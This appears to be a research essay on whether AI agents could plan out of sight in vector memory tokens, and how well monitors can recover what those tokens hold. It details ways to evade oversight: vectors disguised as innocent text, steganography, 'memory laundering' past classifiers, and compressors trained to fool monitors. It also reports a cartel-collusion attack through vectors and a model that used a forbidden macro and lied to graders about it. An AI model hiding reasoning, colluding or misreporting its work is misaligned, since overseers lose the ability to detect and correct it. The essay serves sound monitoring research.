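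The plan would still have to end in an action that appears in the log, such as an edit to the setup script. But a monitor would have to judge the edit without the reasoning that would have shown its purpose, and an agent that can plan in private has more opportunity to make the edit look routine.

### How to measure unread reasoning

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind quantified the second and third premises with a measure called opaque serial depth. They treat everything a system computes as a circuit, a network of simple operations that each take one or two numbers. They mark the points that a person can read, such as the tokens of the chain of thought. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path in the circuit that avoids every marked point.

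Many different circuits can compute the same function f, so the definition uses the shallowest:

depth(f) = min over circuits C that compute f of ( max over paths P in C of length(P) )

This definition avoids arguments about what counts as a layer. It also needs a limit on the size of the circuit, because an enormous lookup table could give the right output for every input in very few steps. In practice, nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a large model, so researchers take any reasonable circuit and report its depth as an upper limit. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper limits on depth from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest.

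The measure counts only steps that have to happen one after another. To add eight numbers, a circuit can add four pairs at the same time, then two pairs of results, then the last pair, which gives a depth of three for seven additions. In general, adding n numbers takes a depth of log₂ n, rounded up, so making a model wider adds much less depth than giving it more layers.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat memory that stores activation vectors as a special case. If a model can read from this memory, process what it finds and write the result back, only the number of writes limits the depth of reasoning it can do without passing through text, regardless of the model's size or the length of its text. They think this limit would usually be too high to be reassuring.

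The definition leaves users to decide what a person can read. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) give rules for deciding this, which first appeared on Redwood Research's blog in September 2026. A token counts as readable if the model originally learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as text or computer code. Developers must also not have added new symbols without human meanings or modified the model to use its words to encode some other kind of data. Memory tokens don't qualify because they are a new kind of output whose meaning doesn't come from human writing.

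A company can use these rules to work out a model's depth before training it, but they don't account for how clear the reasoning turns out to be. If reinforcement learning makes a chain of thought too garbled for anyone to follow, its tokens still count as readable.

### An example with fifty memory updates

For an ordinary transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

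L is the number of layers, d the length of a hidden state, S the number of tokens in the context, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. Take a model with 32 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a context of 131,072 tokens, which are roughly the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the depth in each layer comes from adding up long lists of numbers:

| Operation in one layer | Numbers to add up | Depth |
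|---|---|---|
| Compute queries, keys and values | 4,096 | 12 |
| Compare a query with a key | 128 | 7 |
| Average the values over all positions | 131,072 | 17 |
| Combine the attention heads | 4,096 | 12 |
| First half of the feed-forward step, which processes each position separately | 4,096 | 12 |
| Second half of the feed-forward step | 16,384 | 14 |
| Everything else | – | 8 |
| Total | | 82 |

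Thirty-two layers of 82 give a depth of 2,624 for one forward pass.

Now suppose that this model is an agent that updates a vector memory fifty times. At each update it takes in the previous vectors at its lowest layer, along with new text, and produces the next vectors at its highest. After the last update, it reads the memory once more and acts. The longest unread path runs through all 51 passes:

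51 × 2,624 = 133,824

If the agent had written its notes in text, every path would have ended at a written token, and a new path would have started there. The depth would have stayed at 2,624 no matter how many times the agent updated its notes.

Sheffield and colleagues found no depth above 17,000 among open-weight models that reason in text, and they would be surprised if any company's private model had more than twice that depth. The agent in the example would exceed 17,000 after six updates and a final read. By this measure, a small model with a chained vector memory can do more sequential work without passing through text than the deepest of those open-weight models can do in one pass.

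The figure of 133,824 is an upper limit on what the agent could do, not a measurement, since each update might only copy the old vectors forward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also caution that theoretical depth may not apply well to practice, because real models are far less efficient than the best possible circuit.

### Which designs make the chain longer?

The example describes the design with the longest chain. The same 32-layer agent would have a much lower depth with other vector memories, assuming the compressor has the same dimensions as the reader.

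| Form of memory | Depth after fifty updates |
|---|---|
| Text notes | 2,624 |
| Keys and values for each layer, read back at the same layer | About 2,624 |
| Vectors computed only from text, then used as input | 5,248 |
| Final-layer vectors computed partly from earlier ones, then used as input | 133,824 |

AutoCompressors belong in the bottom row. Their summary vectors come from the model's last layer and go back in as input, and each new summary can draw on all the older ones. In continuous latent reasoning, a model likewise feeds its last hidden state back to itself instead of writing a token. This adds a pass through the model for each reasoning step, while an AutoCompressor adds one for each segment.

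In a memory made of per-layer keys and values, each layer of the reader can read only what the same layer stored. Information can move to later positions and higher layers, but never to a lower layer. Each time it passes from one set of memory tokens to the next, it rises by at least one layer. In a model with 32 layers, information can therefore pass through at most 32 sets in a chain. Gist tokens store this kind of cache, so they don't let reasoning continue indefinitely, even though they hold many more numbers than a single summary vector.

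Such a memory can still be harmful despite its low depth, because depth measures only the length of the reasoning, not how much information is passed on. *LatentMAS*, a multi-agent system, hands each agent's entire cache to the next. According to *KVMARK* (2026), a paper on protecting these caches from tampering, the receiving agent continues as if it had produced the contents itself. The sender could do a modest amount of private reasoning and pass on all of it.

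The low figure also depends on each layer reading only its own part of the cache. Sheffield and colleagues mention a proposed looped transformer that shares its cache across depths, so an early stage of processing one token can read the result of a late stage of processing the previous token. Depth then grows in proportion to the number of tokens, much as in continuous reasoning. A company that reported only its model's number of loops per token would omit this growth.

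When memory is computed only from text, information can bypass text for only one compression and one reading at a time. The compressor turns text into vectors, the agent reads the vectors, and whatever it writes next is text again. Repeating this fifty times doesn't make the path outside text any longer. The in-context autoencoder works this way, as do most of the agent memories described earlier, including Mem-W, ElasticMem and Memorilla. Their vectors may hold inferences, but one memory can't build on another except through text.

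*MemGen* (Zhang, Fu and Yan, 2025) is an exception. It describes a module that writes new vectors from the hidden states of the model that is reasoning. Those hidden states are computed partly from earlier memory tokens, so a new memory can build on an old one. A trigger can activate the module at any comma or full stop, so in the extreme case it could add a new memory after every clause the agent writes.

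A long chain of reasoning also requires the compressor to transform the old memory in a way that can't be computed in parallel. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, passes a hidden state from each token to the next, but Sheffield and colleagues give it only a moderately higher depth than a transformer because a mathematically equivalent calculation can process the tokens in parallel. The same applies to a memory that is updated only by adding new vectors to the old ones or averaging the two. A circuit could do fifty such updates in a few steps, so they would not amount to fifty stages of reasoning.

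A developer could therefore keep much of the saving in context while closing most of the channel. The simplest way is to compute every memory from the original text, never from another memory. When the history is long, this takes more storage and can take more computation, because the system has to keep the text and may have to compress it again. The agent would also lose any benefit from building on its own unwritten conclusions, and that benefit may be why a developer would choose to chain memories.

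### What does training reward?

A design that allows hidden plans will not necessarily produce them. Training a compressor only to reconstruct text does little to encourage storing plans, because the loss falls when the vectors help the reader reproduce the log. An inference helps only if it makes the original words easier to predict, and a note about what to do next takes up space without doing so.

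Training on continuation gives the compressor a somewhat different incentive, which is to keep whatever helps predict the next passage. In an agent's log, that passage includes the agent's later reasoning and actions, so a compressor trained on such logs would benefit from recording what the agent was about to do.

Task reward is the broadest incentive of all. Zhang, Fu and Yan write the goal of an agent with memory as

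maximise E[ R(τ) ]

where τ is the agent's sequence of states and actions on a task and R is its reward for them. Nothing in the formula refers to the accuracy of the memory. If the agent does better when its vectors contain a half-finished plan, training will favour vectors that contain one. MemGen's "planning memory" might be an example of this, although the experiment behind that label could not tell a stored plan from a prompt to plan.

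An agent's plan could end up in unreadable vectors simply because they were a convenient place for it, even though none of this rewards secrecy itself. Redwood Research is also concerned about the pressure developers tend to put on visible reasoning, for instance by rewarding answers that look good or by changing their training when a monitor finds something bad. If an agent can reason elsewhere, this pressure might remove the evidence of a harmful plan from the text but leave the plan intact.

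During training, errors can also pass back directly through memory tokens, but not through written words. If the agent makes a mistake at step 10, training can trace the error back through the vectors and adjust what the compressor wrote at step 9. Over millions of examples, this can produce whatever code works best between the compressor and the agent, and that code need not resemble anything a person would recognise.

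Reinforcement learning can also distort written reasoning, but Redwood Research argues that the risk is smaller because it mostly selects among texts the model already tends to write, which start out close to human language. Under Redwood's rules, a token therefore doesn't count as readable if training has passed gradients (the signals used to adjust each number) back through it. Redwood considered making this the only test but judged that less robust, partly because future training methods might have similar effects without gradients.

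Developers can limit how far back the training signal goes. Chevalier and colleagues cut it off after two compression steps when training their AutoCompressor, so training never directly rewarded a summary for being useful ten segments later. This weakens the incentive to develop long private plans, but when the model is in use, information can still pass through as many summaries as the document requires.

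### Reasons to think the risk is smaller

Redwood Research calls opaque memory banks "somewhat less concerning" than continuous latent reasoning because they work on a longer timescale. A model that reasons continuously in vectors might take a thousand steps within a single answer, which would give a depth of about 2.6 million in the 32-layer example. An agent that updates its memory once a day would take almost three years to build a chain of a thousand steps, and people could test it between updates.

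Redwood Research therefore discusses a looser definition that would exempt loops as slow as one step per day or week. Redwood still counts these loops in its main definition because it finds it "scary" to train a model to repeatedly store and fetch information that people can't understand. The exemption would not cover many systems in this field, since research agents such as MemGen can write new vectors several times in one response.

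Compaction falls somewhere in between. If each compaction in a Codex session produced final-layer vectors built on the previous ones, then after four compactions, roughly the average, the 32-layer model would reach a depth of about 13,000, which is within the range of today's open-weight models. After 37, as in the most heavily compacted sessions, it would reach about 100,000. Both figures are hypothetical, since Codex's compaction items may well contain only text.

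A stronger reason for caution is that the capacity for hidden reasoning is not evidence that any model uses it. On the published evidence, the claim that agents plan secretly in vector memory is conjecture. Limited searches of the literature up to December 2026 turned up no experiment in which an agent carried a covert plan in its own memory tokens, though a company could have unpublished results.

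The closest experiment passed vectors between agents. In *Beyond the Transcript*, Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026) simulated auctions in which some bidders belonged to a cartel that wanted to keep prices low. One member sent another a vector, which the software inserted among the embeddings of the receiver's prompt. The public record showed only the bids. Across four small models, the rate of low bids was 17 to 63 percentage points higher than with independent bidding.

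Kaur and colleagues, rather than the agents, created this channel. They searched for a vector that made the lowest bid more likely, replaced the sender's message with it, and told the receiver to infer the strategic intent of the private signal. They describe the result as a controlled attack, "not the spontaneous emergence of a latent protocol". The independent bidders used for comparison had neither the vector nor the instruction to suppress bids, so part of the increase could come from the instruction. The experiment makes it plausible that a vector can steer a model's decisions without leaving a trace in the text, but this vector carried a fixed message and did not accumulate reasoning.

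Text memory can also hide information. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) describes "memory laundering", in which an agent summarises a toxic conversation in language that a standard classifier labels clean. Agents that later read the summary still behave more toxically. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the summary keeps the attitude of the original but drops the words the classifier detects.

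Models could also hide information deliberately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that transformers can in theory conceal messages in innocent-looking text without detection, which is called undetectable steganography, and they expect that enough fine-tuning could teach a model to do it. *AI 2027* describes a similar possibility as an alternative to its main scenario. Companies train English reasoning to look nice, and the agents learn to send one another subtle messages that seem harmless to monitors. Only requiring agents to keep their memories in English would therefore not guarantee that people understood those memories.

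Even so, an overseer can have another model reword a text note before the agent reads it, an advantage that vectors lack. Rewording preserves the plain meaning but disrupts a code that depends on the choice of words. Redwood Research considered doing this to chains of thought and found that it takes a lot of compute, because each change forces the model to recompute its key-value cache. This should matter much less for compaction, which discards most of the old cache anyway. Rewording can also hurt performance by removing useful details such as expressions of doubt, so a developer would have to check that the agent still works well from the reworded notes.

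### What this changes for safety arguments

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, such as standard transformers, all else being equal, until other methods offer similar insight into a model. But a standard transformer with a chained vector memory can reason over many passes without writing out its reasoning as text. The advice works only if it applies to the whole agent, including what it stores between steps.

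The same gap affects formal arguments that a system is safe. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes a two-part argument in which the developer first shows that the model has no dangerous capabilities without its chain of thought, and then shows that a monitor would notice if the model used its chain of thought for something dangerous. The first part requires evidence that the model can't cause a catastrophe through single forward passes. Testing single passes would not be enough for an agent with a chained vector memory, because the agent might spread its reasoning over fifty of them.

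A developer could test this directly by giving an agent a calculation that is too long to finish in one pass and in which each stage depends on the result of the one before. The agent would go through a series of memory updates while the software replaced all its written output with irrelevant filler. For a second version of the agent, the software would also recompute the memory from the original problem at every update, so that this version could never build on earlier work. If the first version solved longer calculations than the second, and did better with more updates, the additional reasoning must have passed through the memory vectors.

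## Can a monitor recover what memory tokens contain?

A monitor can often recover some of what memory tokens contain, but it cannot reliably tell whether it has recovered everything. The simplest recovery method requires only the ability to run the reader on the stored vectors. Others require many example vectors with known contents, or a second model trained on the reader's internal states.

### Asking the reader to recite

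An in-context autoencoder already has a learned marker that prompts the reader to reproduce the compressed text. A monitor can put this marker after the coding agent's 16 vectors and compare the output with the work log. If the output includes "conf/legacy/app-7f3a.yaml", the vectors almost certainly held the path, because the reader would be very unlikely to produce it by chance. An ordinary phrase such as "the test failed again" is much weaker evidence, since the reader might write it after any log.

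A perfect recitation of the log shows that the vectors contain the log, but they may also contain other information. In the capacity experiments described earlier, many different vectors produced the same recitation. Those vectors could still lead to different actions, because the choice of the next step may depend on parts of the vectors that don't affect the recitation.

*Large Language Model as Token Compressor and Decompressor* (2026) describes a system that compresses text into symbols from a learned set instead of vectors. The system could encode one sentence as several different series of symbols that all decoded to the same meaning. The same symbols also produced different text in different contexts. A monitor that decodes a memory in one context therefore can't assume that the agent gets the same content from it in another.

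A poor recitation is also hard to interpret, because a memory token trained only for tasks may hold information that the model reading it can use but never learned to write out. In *Say More with Less*, Li and colleagues had an unmodified decoder write what text it could from a set of gist vectors. They then gave this text to other models, which shows roughly how much useful content the text keeps.

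On TriviaQA, FlanT5-large answered 19.0% of questions correctly with no passages, 57.3% with the vectors and 67.1% with the full passages, so the vectors provided about 80% of the benefit of the passages. Llama-7B scored 61.7% with no passages, 69.6% with the readable text and 75.1% with the full passages, so the text provided about 59% of the benefit. The gap was much wider for instructions, where the same calculation shows that the vectors provided about 87% of the benefit of the full instruction and the readable text about 21%. The vector and text figures come from different models, which may account for part of the gap, but a monitor reading only the text would probably have missed much of what the vectors contributed.

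### Looking up the nearest words

With access to the numbers themselves, a monitor can look up the word whose embedding is closest to each vector. For a memory token z, this is the word w with the highest value of

e_w · z

where e_w is the embedding of w. The calculation takes almost no time, and the result can look like an ordinary sentence. Unfortunately, the sentence may have nothing to do with what the vectors make the model do.

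Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, demonstrated this with vectors that instruct a model to perform a task. They kept the weights of GPT-2 Large fixed and searched for a short series of vectors that would make it, for example, judge whether a film review was positive. The search minimised

task loss + γ · (squared distance from the embeddings of a chosen text) / (number of vectors)

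The second term pulled the vectors towards a text that Khashabi and colleagues picked in advance, either an instruction for some other task or a random sentence. They used 62 such texts and five classification tasks. In four tasks, the words nearest the vectors overlapped with the chosen text by 94% or more on average, and in the fifth by 86%. Accuracy fell by 0.6% to 2.3% of its original value.

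One set of vectors sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy, although the words nearest to those vectors formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. The words nearest to another set formed a line of program code, but that set rated film reviews about as accurately as vectors found without pulling them towards a chosen text. Pulling the vectors towards a true description of the task worked no better than pulling them towards an unrelated text.

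This is possible because each word is the nearest word to every vector in a region, so infinitely many sets of vectors translate to the same sentence. The model's layers can turn small differences within a region into large differences in behaviour. On the film reviews, the loss of accuracy shrank from 1.2% with the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.2% with the largest, so the disguise may reduce accuracy less in larger models.

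Khashabi and colleagues built these vectors deliberately, and an ordinary compressor's training doesn't reward it for imitating innocent text. But the nearest words still can't prove that a memory is harmless. Khashabi and colleagues describe a company that sells a set of vectors for ranking job applicants. The company shows its customers the nearest words, which read like a fair description of the task, but the vectors discriminate against a minority.

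### Training an inverter

An inverter is a model trained to turn vectors back into the text they came from. To train one, developers run the compressor on many texts and pair each text with its vectors. The idea comes partly from research on search engines. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues showed that a model could recover many short texts word for word from their embeddings. The model guessed a text, compared the guess's embedding with the target, and revised the guess.

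Inverters also work on memory tokens when compression is light, as the earlier results with separately trained decoders showed. However, they are trained to output only the text that went into the compressor. If a vector also holds a plan, mentioning the plan counts as a mistake, so training teaches the inverter to omit plans, which are the most important content for a monitor to recover.

A monitor can partly make up for this by compressing the recovered text again and measuring how far the result is from the original vector. A large difference means the text doesn't account for the whole vector. But the difference may come from errors in the recovered text, and the monitor can't use it to tell what is missing.

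### Probing for one property

A probe is a small classifier that looks for a single property in a model's internal states. In its simplest form, it computes a probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

where z is the vector, and w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples. To find out whether memories contain the rule about the database schema, developers would label some memories that do and some that don't. The finished probe would be cheap enough to run on every memory the agent writes, and it could find the rule even if the reader never recited it.

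The developers have to know what to look for, though. A probe for the schema rule would not detect a plan to change the schema through a setup script. It might also respond to something else that appeared with the rule in the training examples, such as other talk of databases.

### Putting vectors into words

A monitor that doesn't know what to look for needs something more open-ended. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about a model's hidden states. In the version that Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) describe in *Activation Oracles*, the software inserts each vector v at a placeholder in the oracle's prompt, by adding it to the hidden state h that the oracle has computed there:

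h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples, including questions about system prompts, yes-or-no questions about texts, and predictions of the words before or after a passage.

In one test, the models being examined had learned to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word from hidden states alone 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. It also made many wrong guesses, and it often answered with little evidence because it had not been trained to express uncertainty.

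*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) improved the training data and the way the oracle receives vectors, but its oracles still frequently invented details. On a secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the same question was asked ten times and at least eight answers agreed, the shared answer was right 94.3% of the time, but such agreement occurred in only 19.4% of cases. A monitor that accepted only these answers would usually be right, but it would have no answer about four times out of five. When trained for narrow tasks, the oracles did no better than simple probes.

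They also warn about text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from a vector and answers from that text alone. This would be a particular problem with memory tokens because they are meant to store text. An oracle could answer every question about the log correctly and still miss everything in the tokens that didn't come from the log.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, from May 2026, describe a hidden state without needing a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. The verbaliser turns a hidden state h into a description of up to about 500 tokens, and the reconstructor turns the description back into a vector ĥ. Training reduces the distance between h and ĥ. The share of variation that survives the round trip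 is

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average hidden state. For three Claude models, it reached 0.6 to 0.8.

These descriptions have revealed reasoning that a model didn't write down. During its training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that prohibited macros, and added a line to its program claiming it had used none. According to the descriptions, the model was thinking about whoever would grade the work and meant the line to mislead them.

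The descriptions also contain false claims, at what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call a "substantial rate". For a passage about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king the passage doesn't mention. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring positions. Recurrence may be less useful with 16 memory tokens, because each could hold different material.

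Anthropic acknowledges that it can't directly check whether a description is accurate, since nobody knows what the hidden state encodes, so it uses the reconstruction error as a substitute. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that an accurate reconstruction shows only that the description identifies the state, not that the description is correct. For example, a hidden state might register that a prompt looks artificial, while the verbaliser describes it as a belief that the model is being tested. The reconstructor can still recover the vector if it has learned to associate that phrase with that state. Making the prompt more realistic, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did to check their descriptions, would change the state whichever interpretation is right.

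The round trip also leaves 20% to 40% of the variation unexplained, and that part could contain a plan. Recording which of two files to edit might change a vector only slightly, so training would do little to make the verbaliser mention it. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found evidence of this mismatch between training and use. Reconstruction kept improving during training, but the descriptions became less informative about some things an auditor might want to know, such as the calculation behind an answer.

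Bazzani and Mossing made the descriptions more useful on most of their tests by giving the verbaliser several layers at once and penalising false claims near the end of training. These changes made it better at naming secret words, but no better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. This may be because the hidden states contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

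One of Bazzani and Mossing's experiments bears on compressors that average hidden states, as many recent ones do. To save money, they described the average of several neighbouring states instead of each one. Averaging made secret words harder to find, because the words showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply. It made invented facts easier to find, as long as the average didn't extend beyond the invented passage. A plan that appeared at only one position might likewise be harder to find in an averaged memory token, though it would then also be harder for the agent to use.

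Describing a vector takes about 500 tokens, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical for transcripts of more than about ten thousand tokens. Memory tokens are few enough to make it practical. Describing the coding agent's 16 vectors would take about 8,000 tokens, compared with three million for every position in its log. The verbaliser would probably need new training first, because it was trained on hidden states from one layer of an ordinary model, not on a compressor's output.

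### A comparison on unwritten reasoning

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared several kinds of monitor on models that reason in vectors and models that reason in text. All the models were versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. One wrote out its reasoning, one answered directly, and two, CODI and SIM-CoT, replaced the written reasoning with six vectors. CODI learns its vectors by imitating a model that reasons in text. SIM-CoT adds a decoder during training that must reconstruct one written step from each vector.

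The monitors had to detect whether a hint had changed the model's answer. The software added a sentence such as "I think the answer is 1020" to a mathematics problem or a multiple-choice question, and compared the result with the model's answer to the same question without the hint:

Y = 1 if the answer changed and now matches the hint, and Y = 0 otherwise

The monitors saw only the run with the hint. Because the hints were correct, the model might have reached the same answer without them, so a matching answer was weak evidence that it had used the hint. The original models didn't all follow hints, so Ferreira and colleagues trained them to do so and saved versions that relied on hints to different degrees.

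Some monitors were fine-tuned language models that read the written reasoning, the answer alone, or the answer with a translation of the vectors into words. The translations came from SIM-CoT's decoder or from the logit lens, which applies a model's final word-scoring step to its internal vectors. The other main type was a probe on the hidden states at the answer.

The table gives each monitor's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random case of reliance on the hint higher than a random case without such reliance. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. In each cell, the first number is for the kind of questions the monitor was trained on, and the second is for a different set of questions. The paper reports the second number and the change from the first, so the first is calculated by subtraction and may be off by 0.01.

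| Model and monitor | Mathematics | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, text monitor | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.68 → 0.64 |
| Written reasoning, probe | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.81 → 0.76 |
| CODI, answer alone | 0.81 → 0.81 | 0.78 → 0.64 |
| CODI, logit lens | 0.89 → 0.83 | 0.77 → 0.63 |
| CODI, probe | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT, answer alone | 0.81 → 0.78 | 0.79 → 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT, logit lens | 0.89 → 0.79 | 0.77 → 0.57 |
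| SIM-CoT, decoder | 0.83 → 0.74 | 0.80 → 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT, probe | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.78 → 0.53 |

For these three models, flagging every answer that matched the hint scored about 0.6. Probes were the most consistent monitors. In mathematics, they did about equally well whether the model reasoned in text or in vectors. Text monitors did almost as well as the probes when given logit-lens translations of the vectors. In question answering, text monitors given the translations did barely better than those given only the answer, and CODI's probe did much better than either.

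Ferreira and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to contradictions in the reasoning. When the text-reasoning model relied on a hint in mathematics, its answer contradicted its last written calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% when it didn't rely on the hint. In question answering, where a model can find plausible support for almost any option, the figures were 26% and 7%. When the researchers created contradictions by swapping in reasoning from other questions, the text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

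The translations were also worse in question answering. In mathematics, they often included numbers from the right calculation, but in question answering, SIM-CoT's decoder turned every vector into an uninformative phrase starting with "People". So training each vector to match a written step didn't make the vectors readable on this task.

Monitors still worked fairly well on new mathematics problems but did badly on new questions of the other kind, especially for models that reasoned in vectors. On those questions, SIM-CoT's probe did barely better than guessing. Testing the probe only on familiar questions would not have revealed this failure.

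### From reasoning to stored memory

These results apply only partly to memory tokens. Ferreira and colleagues studied vectors that a model uses within a single short answer, whereas an agent's memory may stand for thousands of tokens on many subjects, and the agent may read it much later. They could also label every example by rerunning the model without the hint, but nobody has such labels for a plan they don't know exists. Finally, their models had learned to follow hints but not to hide that they did, and they note that other research has found that models can learn to evade probes.

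The best monitors in the study also read the hidden states at the answer, not the reasoning vectors. For the model that did no reasoning before answering, probes of those states scored 0.91 in mathematics and 0.94 in question answering. When Ferreira and colleagues restricted the monitors to the reasoning, probes still did better than translated text for the vector models in mathematics, but scores in question answering were generally lower. This suggests a developer may learn more by probing an agent while it acts on a memory than by probing the stored vectors. However, the warning would then come only when the agent acts, perhaps long after it stored the plan.

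Tests on memory tokens have mostly examined how they represent their input. Ye and colleagues, for instance, mapped which words each slot drew on in 1,000 passages. This shows where the information came from but not what the slot kept, and the map could look the same if the slot also held an inference. *VisCo* (2026), a paper on an image compressor, reports that a model sometimes did better with memory tokens than with the full image, and concludes that the tokens are more than a summary. That could be true, but compression might also have helped by removing distracting detail.

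### Planting something for the monitor to find

A more informative experiment would plant known content in an agent's vector memory, keep it out of the log, and test whether monitors can find it without knowing what to look for. The closest precedent is Bazzani and Mossing's work on secret words and on concepts that they injected into hidden states. For the coding agent, the experiment could go as follows:

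1. Compress the log together with an additional sentence, such as "Change the schema through the setup script, which nobody reviews". Remove the sentence from the copy of the log that the monitors see.
2. Compress the same log without the sentence, as a control.
3. Check that the agent uses the setup script more often with the planted memory than with the control. If it doesn't, the sentence may not have survived compression, and a monitor's failure to find it would mean little.
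4. Give the monitors the log and one of the two memories, and ask whether the memory contains anything that the log doesn't, and if so, what.

The experiment should score separately whether a monitor notices that something was planted and whether it can say what. A monitor that recompresses the log and compares the vectors would easily notice the planted sentence but couldn't say what it was. This method also fails when a memory depends on older memories that the agent has deleted. A probe trained on examples of the planted sentence would show whether the information is detectable at all, and the gap between its score and the other monitors' scores would show how much success depends on knowing what to look for.

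False alarms matter as much as detection, and a monitor's AUROC can be high even when most of its warnings are wrong. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of memories that contain a hidden plan and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If one memory in a thousand contains such a plan, the monitor will catch an average of 0.8 plans and raise about 50 false alarms per 1,000 memories, so fewer than 2% of its warnings will be correct.

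A monitor can probably find a sentence that was once text more easily than a plan the agent formed in its vectors. Researchers could make the test harder by training the compressor to produce memories that still reproduce the log perfectly but steer the agent towards a chosen action. They could also spread the plan over several memory updates, so that no single set of vectors contains all of it. In the hardest version, they would also penalise the compressor during training whenever a monitor detected the plan. They would then have to test it with monitors kept out of training, because the compressor might have learned to fool only the ones it was trained against.
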